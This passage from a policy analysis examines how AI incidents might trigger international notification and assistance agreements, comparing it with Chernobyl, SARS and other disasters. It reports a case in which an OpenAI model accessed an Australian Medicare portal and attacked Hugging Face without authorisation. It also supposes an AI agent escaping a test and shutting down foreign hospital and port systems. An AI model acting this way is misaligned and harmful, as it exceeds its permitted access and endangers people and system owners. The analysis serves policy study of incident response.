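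Ortega's plan is the most complete domestic version. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not, for example, enable a major cyberattack. Any event that weakened a claim in that argument would count as an incident. The government could then coordinate emergency containment, examine the model and order all relevant companies to improve their safeguards. This definition stays current because each company updates its own case. But it would make a poor international trigger because the cases could differ, so two companies could have the same accident and only one would have to report it. The plan also excludes models that have not been released to the public.

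The domestic and international deadlines have to fit together. California usually gives companies 15 days from discovery to report an incident. If an agreement gave governments 48 hours from the same moment, the US government could be in breach 13 days before the company had to tell anybody. A workable agreement would give the company 24 hours to tell its government, and the government a few more hours to tell other governments. Drafters could also make the company notify the owner of the affected system directly at the same time, so the owner wouldn't have to wait for a government to pass on the warning.

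In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend first working out who can observe each stage of an accident. Companies may accept a duty to report, as OpenAI has said it would. They will probably ask that reports stay confidential and not be used to punish them, as the memo also proposes. Keeping reports confidential is reasonable if it means getting them sooner, but a general promise of no punishment would protect reckless companies.

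### Where the proposals disagree

| | Gomez and colleagues | Elmgren and Koh | Ruhl | The one-page memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country | US and China | US and China | US and China |
| Obligation | Left open | Voluntary | An agreement like that of 1971 | Voluntary |
| Slow or repeated harm | Included | Excluded | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Military AI | Included in the rules, excluded in the test | Excluded | Included | Not addressed |
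| Notice before anything goes wrong | No | Routine exchanges | Major training runs and new military systems | No |

The widest gap concerns advance notice. Ruhl modelled his proposal on the notices that Washington and Moscow give each other before missile tests. Neither side could easily check the other's notices of training runs, because a training run isn't visible the way a missile in flight is, and each side would reveal its companies' plans. When Ruhl wrote, an executive order also required American developers to report large training runs to their own government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

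Commentators also disagree about whether the terms should be binding. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, for treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, because he wants it to produce constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. A voluntary channel is certainly quicker to set up, but governments will use it only for warnings they want to send, and a victim most needs the ones they would rather withhold. Making notification compulsory for one or two named events, and voluntary for the rest, would add little difficulty.

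### The Medicare case under two of the triggers

Suppose the United States and Australia had adopted the eight questions before June 2026. An AI system caused the incident, and the rules covered it, but the third question would already have been difficult to answer. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its model, but it didn't know it needed to, and it added the relevant monitoring only afterwards. A strict official would say that the company lacked a confirmed ability to intervene and would escalate.

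A lenient official would go on to question 4 and find OpenAI's other intrusions. The attack on Hugging Face began 22 days after the Medicare access, within the 30-day window for incidents with a shared technical cause. Together, the incidents affected Australia and the United States, so question 6 would lead to escalation if unauthorised access counts as harm. The Medicare access would justify an alert at most if considered alone, because the portal was separate from the systems that hold claims and payments.

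The incident may not meet the memo's thresholds. Nobody was hurt, and a statistics portal is probably not critical infrastructure. The investigation may have cost more than $200,000, but the memo doesn't say whether such costs count.

| | Eight questions | The memo's numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Warning due? | Yes on a strict reading or as part of a group, otherwise an alert or nothing | Probably not |
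| When? | No deadline, but no later than 12 August in practice, once OpenAI had recorded the incident | If due, by early 21 June, 52 days before that record |
| To whom? | Not specified | Australia's national point of contact |

Elmgren and Koh's definition would not have covered the case either, because nothing required a large-scale response. If a rule had required companies to report unauthorised entry into a foreign government's computers within 24 hours, Washington would have received a warning by 13 August, four weeks before OpenAI's email, and Canberra would have received one soon afterwards.

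### What emergency help would consist of

Gomez and colleagues include a question about whether the affected country can cope, but none of their written rules depends on the answer. Elmgren and Koh limit their channel to communication. China Daily (2026) quotes an adviser to an American foundation on US–China relations who wants emergency channels for AI-enabled attacks on critical systems and shared information on misuse. None of these proposals amounts to an Assistance Convention for AI, so the best evidence on assistance comes from cyberattacks and computer failures.

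**Technical signs of an attack.** National computer emergency teams already exchange the addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that intruders leave. This takes little effort, and a government can do it without letting foreigners in. The traces may go out of date faster when an AI agent can rewrite its tools during the attack, so the teams have to share them within hours.

**Forensic teams.** After Iranian hackers attacked Albania's government in July 2022, the FBI and Microsoft helped investigate and found that the intruders had first got in about 14 months earlier. After an AI accident, the evidence is split between the victim and the developer. A team in Canberra could have studied the portal's logs, but OpenAI held the record of what the model was trying to do. An assistance clause should therefore allow experts to travel and also require the developer's government to secure such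 records. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention already provides round-the-clock contacts and a procedure for preserving data quickly, but China and Russia have not joined it.

**Cutting off accounts and computing power.** When Anthropic found the espionage campaign in the table above, it could close the hackers' accounts because they were using its service. If an agent runs on rented servers in a third country, someone there must identify the customer renting them and have the legal power to disconnect it. That can take a long time. In January 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers, after a long joint investigation, and the network was running again by November. A treaty could let a government request a freeze of a few days, followed by a review in case the customer is legitimate, such as a hospital.

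After an AI accident, countries may need technicians more than they need a patch. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it in under 80 minutes, but staff around the world had to repair many of the machines by hand. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread because many organisations, including British hospitals, had not installed a fix that Microsoft had released two months earlier.

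**Medical supplies.** In June 2024 a cyberattack on a laboratory company in London made it hard for hospitals to match patients' blood, and the health service appealed for donors of type O, which is safe for most people. An AI accident that stopped hospital computers could create similar shortages. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, existing health rules would apply, and a separate AI clause on vaccines would mostly duplicate them.

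Governments usually get this sort of help from friendly countries. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping did promise that their countries would respond promptly to each other's requests about malicious cyber activity, but the high-level dialogue meant to follow up on that promise last met in 2017. Even friendly countries can be slow to provide money. After criminals crippled Costa Rica's finance ministry in April 2022, the United States took until the following March to announce $25 million in aid.

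Under the 1986 rule, the country asking for help takes over claims against the helpers. An AI agreement would need to change this rule in one way, because the most useful helper after an accident may be the company that caused it. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), for example, offers support for the country's cyber defences as part of an apology. Few governments would agree to protect such a company from claims over the original accident, and the agreement should say that they don't have to.

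### Models that nobody can recall

ChatGPT and Claude run on computers that their developers control or rent, so the developers can block a user, change the model or withdraw it within hours. The developer of an *open-weight* model instead publishes the weights as files, and anyone with suitable hardware can download them and run the model without an internet connection. The developer doesn't know where all the copies are and can't switch them off. Deleting the original files only stops new downloads from that site.

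Users can also retrain their copies to remove the safeguards, often cheaply, and share the result under another name. A leak has the same effect as publication. In February 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

Gomez and colleagues divide recovery from an accident into four steps: stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and repairing the damage to society. They treat the last two steps as impossible if nobody can regain control, and nobody can regain control of a dangerous open-weight model once strangers have copies. Yet their list of events for immediate escalation includes only stolen weights, not weights that a company has published and later found to be dangerous. An agreement should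 cover both, because other countries face the same risk either way.

A warning about such a model would still be useful, though it couldn't lead to a recall. Software makers could repair the weaknesses the model exploits, cloud companies could refuse to run it, and firms that make DNA to order could screen their customers more closely. These steps take time, so the developer's government would need to send the warning when it learns what the model can do, without waiting for the first attack.

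## Judging whether an accident will produce an agreement

After a serious AI accident, governments could take much of an agreement from drafts that researchers have already written, but it is harder to judge whether they would. *The politics of international regime formation* (Young, 1989) asks why states agree on some cross-border problems and fail to agree on others that look similar. Even when states do agree, they are usually slow. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zurn, 1995) says it is not uncommon for them to take two decades or more to settle the terms. The 1986 nuclear accident conventions, which took five months, were a rare exception.

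### Policy windows and focusing events

The best-known theory of how crises change policy comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published it in 1984. As Signé explains in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon described three streams that normally flow separately:

- **Problems:** an event or a set of figures persuades officials that they need to deal with something.
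- **Policies:** experts have worked out a solution that looks feasible.
- **Politics:** the public mood, an election or a new leader makes action attractive.

When the three come together, a *policy window* opens briefly. Someone still has to use it to push their preferred solution, and Kingdon called such people policy entrepreneurs.

The theory fits 1986 well. The fallout was the problem, and Eklund's old proposal and the IAEA's guidelines supplied the policy. The politics were favourable because Western governments wanted faster warnings and Gorbachev wanted to repair his country's reputation. Eklund had the same proposal ready in 1979, but the Board thought guidelines were enough to solve any problem it saw.

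According to Signé, later researchers split the window in two. An issue gets onto the agenda in the first window, and governments adopt a policy in the second. One of these researchers argues that the first window produces only a commitment, and that different people then have to bargain over the details. The US–China incident channel seems to be at this stage, with a promise but no published terms.

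Birkland's *After Disaster* studies *focusing events* by comparing the political effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses his definition of a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will attract.

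By this definition, Chernobyl was a strong candidate, at least outside the Soviet Union, because ministers and newspaper readers in other countries heard the news within hours of each other. The Medicare breach was a weak candidate because it was almost three months old when the Australian government heard of it, and it hurt nobody.

DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a classic focusing event, because experts had expected a pandemic and it spread worldwide over a long period. It dominated the news and the US Congress's agenda, but by the time they wrote, governments had learned little from it that would help with the next pandemic. An AI accident could be sudden like Chernobyl, such as a week-long power cut, or it could build up gradually, such as damage to the mental health of chatbot users.

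These theories are much better at explaining a policy change afterwards than at predicting one. Signé notes that critics have questioned whether Kingdon's framework makes testable predictions. Others have since tried to turn it into measurable propositions. The framework also describes a single government, whereas a treaty needs a window to open in many governments at once. Even when an event gets attention, action may not follow. School shootings in the United States regularly reach the top of the agenda but seldom change the law, because rival groups promote opposing explanations. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research showing that single events tend not to open a window, and that experience usually has to accumulate first. Chernobyl may have had so much effect partly because it was the second reactor accident in seven years.

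### Seven disasters compared

The table shows the number of months from each disaster to the adoption of an agreement. For the two diseases, the count starts when the World Health Organization (WHO) first issued a global alert or declared an emergency. For the financial crisis, it starts when the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

| Disaster | Agreement | Months | Binding? | Was there a responsible body? | Was a draft ready? |
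|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | IAEA guidelines | 58 and 70 | No | IAEA | No, only a proposal |
| Bhopal, 1984 | Convention on major industrial accidents | 103 | Yes, for the few that joined | Several, none clearly in charge | No |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Notification and Assistance Conventions | 5 | Yes | IAEA | Largely, in the guidelines |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Convention on Nuclear Safety | 98 | Yes | IAEA | No, only advisory codes |
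| Sandoz, 1986 | Rhine Action Programme | 11 | No | Rhine commission | No |
| SARS, 2003 | Revised International Health Regulations | 26 | Yes | WHO | Partly, revision began in 1995 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Financial Stability Board | 7 | No | Its predecessor | Partly |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Basel III rules for banks | 27 | No | Basel Committee | Partly, in earlier rules |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Agreement | 64 | Not yet in force | WHO | No |

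In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The leak killed far more people than the immediate effects of Chernobyl did, but the gas stayed in India. India sued the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, and settled for $470 million in 1989. The International Labour Organization adopted the convention in the table in 1993, and only about twenty states have joined it.

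On 1 November 1986 a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel caught fire, and water from the fire hoses washed pesticides into the Rhine. The accident killed no people, but the pesticides killed fish far downstream in other countries. Within a year, ministers from the Rhine states had adopted a programme to halve the discharge of many pollutants and bring back the salmon. The programme was a political promise, and there was no new binding treaty on the river until 1999.

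SARS, a lung disease that spread from southern China, is the closest parallel to Chernobyl in subject, because both were followed by new rules on reporting emergencies. China was slow to report the outbreak, and the revised International Health Regulations gave governments 24 hours to notify the WHO once they judge that an event may be an international emergency. Governments had asked for a revision in 1995, so SARS sped up work that was already under way.

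The Pandemic Agreement's adoption date is misleading because countries still can't sign or ratify it. Governments adopted it on 20 May 2025, according to WHO, but left for later an annex that would require the rapid sharing of dangerous pathogens and a fair share of the resulting vaccines and medicines. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is finished, as WHO (2026) explains. The World Health Assembly had hoped to approve the annex in May 2026 but extended the talks by a year. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, report that developing countries want companies to sign binding contracts when they get access to a pathogen. In September, Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that one of the agreement's architects was concerned about the delays. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize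 Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027, which is more than seven years after the COVID-19 emergency began.

The drafters of the 1986 conventions faced a similar dispute over who should pay for damage, and they left it out. The pandemic negotiators could not easily do the same. Poorer countries have pathogens that richer countries want to study, and they would lose their best leverage if they signed first and negotiated the benefits later.

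### Cases that drop out of memory

Disasters led to many famous treaties, but looking only at those treaties is a poor way to estimate how often disasters lead to one. The table starts with disasters instead, but they are still the ones people remember.

A serious incident does not always lead quickly to a binding agreement. In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale in north-west England, and the radioactive plume reached continental Europe. The IAEA was already ten weeks old, but countries did not adopt a treaty on warning each other of nuclear accidents until 29 years later. After Fukushima, the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety took almost four years to adopt a non-binding declaration. In May 2017 the WannaCry software spread around the world, locking computers and demanding payment. The following month, a group of government experts at the United Nations failed to agree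 on a report about how states should behave in cyberspace.

An accident is not enough to produce an agreement, and it is not always necessary. The United States and the Soviet Union made their 1971 accidents agreement without a disaster, as the United States and China did with the incident channel.

### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

Chernobyl is the only disaster in the table after which governments adopted binding rules within a year. The other two quick results, the Financial Stability Board and the Rhine programme, were non-binding political arrangements. There is therefore only one good precedent for the hope that an AI accident will lead to a binding treaty within months.

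The best evidence about speed comes from comparing the two Chernobyl rows. The accident, the agency and most of the governments were the same, yet a treaty on warnings took 5 months and a treaty on reactor safety took 98, so the accident's severity can't explain the difference. The warning treaty required little more than a message, while the safety treaty touched on how states build, run and close their power plants. The warning treaty also started from an existing draft, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of modest demands from that of good preparation.

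Preparation seems to matter in other cases too. The SARS negotiators had years of work to build on and finished in 26 months. Those who started afresh after COVID-19 took 64 months, although COVID-19 killed far more people. The Rhine programme is an exception, since officials wrote it after the fire and still finished within a year.

Nearly every case in the table, including the slowest, had a responsible body, so having one can't explain why some agreements came faster than others. It may still be necessary for a fast agreement, since every fast case had one.

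In all the fast cases, the source of the harm was clear and the harm crossed borders. The harm from Three Mile Island and Bhopal did not cross borders. COVID-19 spread to every country, but China and the United States bitterly disputed its origin. The responsible government's attitude probably mattered too. Gorbachev himself proposed a warning system 18 days after the explosion, whereas China resisted outside inquiries into the origin of COVID-19.

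The five conditions are modest demands, a prepared text, an existing body, clear cross-border harm and a willing government at the source. Seven disasters are far too few to test them, especially since several of the conditions usually occurred together. Levy and colleagues criticized their whole field for the same problem, since most studies covered one case or a handful. If any condition deserves more weight, it is modest demands, because the fast case and the slow one followed the same accident.

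### The argument that a crisis would open the way

The fullest argument that an AI crisis could lead to agreement is in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London research institute Chatham House. The paper starts from the view that binding international rules are nearly impossible under present conditions. The United States has no reason to restrict its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' model weights. A crisis could change this by making inaction too damaging. It shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who normally block them, though only until attention moves on.

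They studied three crises. During the 2008 financial crisis, governments gave more power to central banks, finance ministries and the G20. These institutions already existed and broadly understood how the panic was spreading. The WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution was in charge. They treat COVID-19 as a warning because, even in a huge shared emergency, experts became political targets and governments blamed one another.

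Wilkinson and colleagues draw four conditions for success from these cases: harm to all the major powers alike, existing institutions, agreement on the facts, and concentrated authority. They think a financial or infrastructure crisis that hits every major power offers the best chance of success.

Chernobyl meets only two of the four conditions. The harm was uneven, since the Soviet Union suffered most and the United States hardly at all, and authority was not concentrated, because 62 states negotiated by consensus. COVID-19 harmed all the major powers and still led to a slow and unfinished agreement. Equal harm may be important for expensive rules, such as bank capital requirements, but it seems unnecessary for a promise to send warnings.

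The paper also credits Chernobyl with overcoming Cold War tensions that had blocked binding conventions. But the IAEA's Board had rejected such conventions because it preferred guidelines, and an AI treaty could face the same objection. Governments that consider voluntary reporting good enough may reject a treaty even when relations between them are good.

The paper's description of talks on global AI governance as at a standstill is now partly out of date. Six months after it was published in March 2026, the United States and China announced their channel without a crisis on the scale the paper described. But the channel is voluntary and still has no published rules, so the paper's argument about binding agreements holds.

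The most practical advice from Wilkinson and colleagues is to prepare texts in advance. Diplomats had a full draft on phasing out hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, years before governments were ready to adopt it in Kigali in 2016. For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend settling an agreement's scope and main duties now and leaving the rest in modules that governments can choose from to suit the crisis that occurs.

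### The conditions applied to an AI accident

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at an American company and shuts down hospital and port computers in China, Germany and Brazil for a week. Some patients die because their treatment is delayed. The harm is sudden, severe and international, so the accident would count as a focusing event under Birkland's definition.

Governments could make only modest demands, such as a duty to report AI agents that enter foreign computers. But if the accident closed hospitals for a week, voters might think a promise of better warnings was far too weak. Politicians could then ask for limits on the models themselves, and the talks would start to resemble those on reactor safety.

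**A prepared text.** Think tanks have drafted triggers, forms and deadlines for reporting AI accidents. Government experts from both superpowers had agreed on the 1985 nuclear guidelines before Chernobyl. No AI text is known to have gone through that process. Chinese negotiators could reuse wording from a Washington think tank's draft, but they still wouldn't know what the American government could accept.

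AI has no existing body equivalent to the IAEA in 1986. China was not among the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes. The United Nations includes everybody and has set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI, but Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that it has the speed or technical skill for a crisis. Washington and Beijing could use their own new channel and let others join later, but Germany and Brazil, which were also victims, would then have little say in the terms.

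The cross-border harm here is clear, but its source may not be. After WannaCry, the United States took seven months to formally blame North Korea, longer than the whole 1986 negotiation. Hugging Face found out who was responsible sooner, because OpenAI admitted five days after the public announcement that its models were responsible. A company facing claims for dozens of deaths might be slower to come forward. Even with an admission, engineers could argue for months about whether the fault lay in the model, the test environment or the hospitals' old software.

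**A willing government.** The American government would have to admit that a domestic company had caused deaths in China. After Chernobyl, Gorbachev was able to blame the plant's staff and present himself as a reformer. An American president could similarly blame the company, and might then find a proposal for warnings attractive. If the president instead blamed the hospitals for being careless, an early agreement would be unlikely.

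So none of the five conditions would be certain to hold on the first day. If the accident were much smaller, with no deaths and a company that admitted it at once, governments might reach a warning agreement more easily but would have less reason to seek one.

### Suspicion, secrets and speed

The Chinese government might not believe that the event was an accident. Even Hugging Face, an American company hit by another American company, at first called its case an attack. Chinese officials watching ports close would have to consider whether a rival state was responsible, and an American denial would do little to convince them without evidence. Suspicion could speed up an agreement on crisis messages, as the Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, but it would do little to encourage the Chinese and American governments to share technical details.

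Such details are sensitive even in peacetime. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) discusses the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that simple safety measures were fairly easy to share, but more complex ones required close technical work and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing secrets. The objection is therefore much stronger against joint work on safeguards than against a short warning. For example, a government can warn that an escaped agent is attacking hospital systems without explaining how its developer trained it.

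The private ownership of AI companies is a weaker objection than it seems. A private company ran Three Mile Island, and the Notification Convention puts the duty to report on the state, whoever owns the plant. A similar AI treaty wouldn't need companies as parties, but governments would need laws that make companies report accidents to them, and companies can lobby against those laws. Signé cites research that calls large technology firms "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can influence how governments define a problem, which solutions they consider and whether the politics are favourable. But a company in trouble may prefer clear rules to angry legislators. After Australia's breach, OpenAI said it would support compulsory reporting.

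If an AI accident spreads quickly, it is less clear what an agreement would achieve. Chernobyl's cloud took more than a day to reach Sweden, so a prompt warning would have given people time to prepare. An AI agent could reach as many countries in minutes. But people can sometimes limit the harm after the spread begins. A researcher largely stopped the WannaCry worm within a day by registering a web address that it checked before spreading. Anyone who heard how it worked could still protect other computers by installing Microsoft's update. For faster accidents, governments would have to agree on automatic cut-offs, which are more intrusive and so would likely take longer to negotiate.

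### Criticism of the nuclear analogy

Many researchers think nuclear history is a poor guide to AI. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collected the main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium. Private companies lead AI development, the technology changes quickly, and governments disagree about its dangers in a way that they did not about nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

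Much of this criticism is aimed at proposals for an "IAEA for AI" with inspectors and controls, which a warning treaty doesn't need. AI's generality is a reason to list the particular events that would trigger a warning, but it doesn't make warnings pointless. The objection about detection is more serious. Sweden's instruments detected the radiation in 1986, which put pressure on Moscow, and no comparable network could put that pressure on an AI company today.

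The comparison with Hiroshima is less convincing. After 1945, shared fear led governments to seriously discuss ambitious ideas, including the American Baruch Plan to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union shared the fear but rejected the plan, partly because it thought the plan would preserve the American lead. China would probably react the same way if the United States responded to an AI accident by proposing limits that preserved its own companies' lead. A duty to warn would avoid this objection because it would not change either country's position in the race.

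Hatz defends the analogy as useful even where the two fields differ, because it gives researchers concepts, examples of failure and a wider range of ideas. This is a fair defence of reading nuclear history, and drafters can borrow a contact list or an opt-out from the 1986 conventions. But if someone predicts that an AI accident will lead to a treaty because a reactor accident did, the prediction depends on how alike the two situations are. Some of the works in the review also warn that nuclear history is a single case, with no way to see what would have happened otherwise.

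### Domestic rules or more rivalry

Disasters most often lead to changes in domestic law, since one government can act faster than many and its voters hold it responsible. In 1986, less than two years after Bhopal, the US Congress required companies to tell local authorities about dangerous chemicals, and India passed a broad environmental law. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill off Alaska broke a long deadlock in Congress, as DeLeo and colleagues recount, and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Australia's response to the Medicare breach has so far followed this pattern, with 18 domestic recommendations and no treaty.

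Domestic rules can help or hinder a later agreement. If the United States and China both required companies to report escaped AI agents within 24 hours, their governments would have reports to share. If they chose different definitions and deadlines, negotiators would have to reconcile them, and each country's companies would defend the rules they already knew.

An accident could also turn the public against AI without making anyone safer. Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* warns of a backlash like the one against nuclear power. It cites estimates that reactor construction worldwide fell by 72 per cent after Three Mile Island, and that countries were over 90 per cent less likely to build nuclear plants after Chernobyl than before. These figures probably overstate the effect of the accidents, since American utilities had been cancelling reactors for years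 because of high costs and weak demand. The article also warns that a slowdown in America would let China overtake it. If American officials feared this after an accident, they might protect their companies from new rules and treat any Chinese proposal as an attempt to hold America back.

Rivals can still reach an agreement while their relations are getting worse. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. Relations between Washington and Moscow worsened further. Yet in May 1984, a little over eight months later, the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization unanimously adopted a treaty amendment against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. As in 1986, both sides already belonged to the organization that adopted the agreement, and the agreement was narrow. The amendment didn't enter into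 force until 1998, because it needed ratification by far more states than the three required for the 1986 conventions.

### Signs in the first weeks

After an AI accident, an early sign of whether an agreement will follow is how soon governments formally ask somebody to write one. After Chernobyl, this took 25 days. The Rhine ministers asked their commission for a programme within seven weeks of the Sandoz fire, and 11 weeks after the SARS alert, the WHO's members set up a group to finish the new health regulations. After COVID-19, governments took 22 months to decide to negotiate. After Three Mile Island, the IAEA's Board waited nearly three years before it asked for experts on emergency help.

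This sign is partly circular, because the total time includes the wait for a mandate. It is still useful because it appears long before the result. The mandate's content matters too. In May 1986 the Board asked for agreements on two subjects its staff had already worked on. If governments respond to an AI accident by asking for a comprehensive treaty on AI safety, even a mandate in the first month would probably lead to years of talks.
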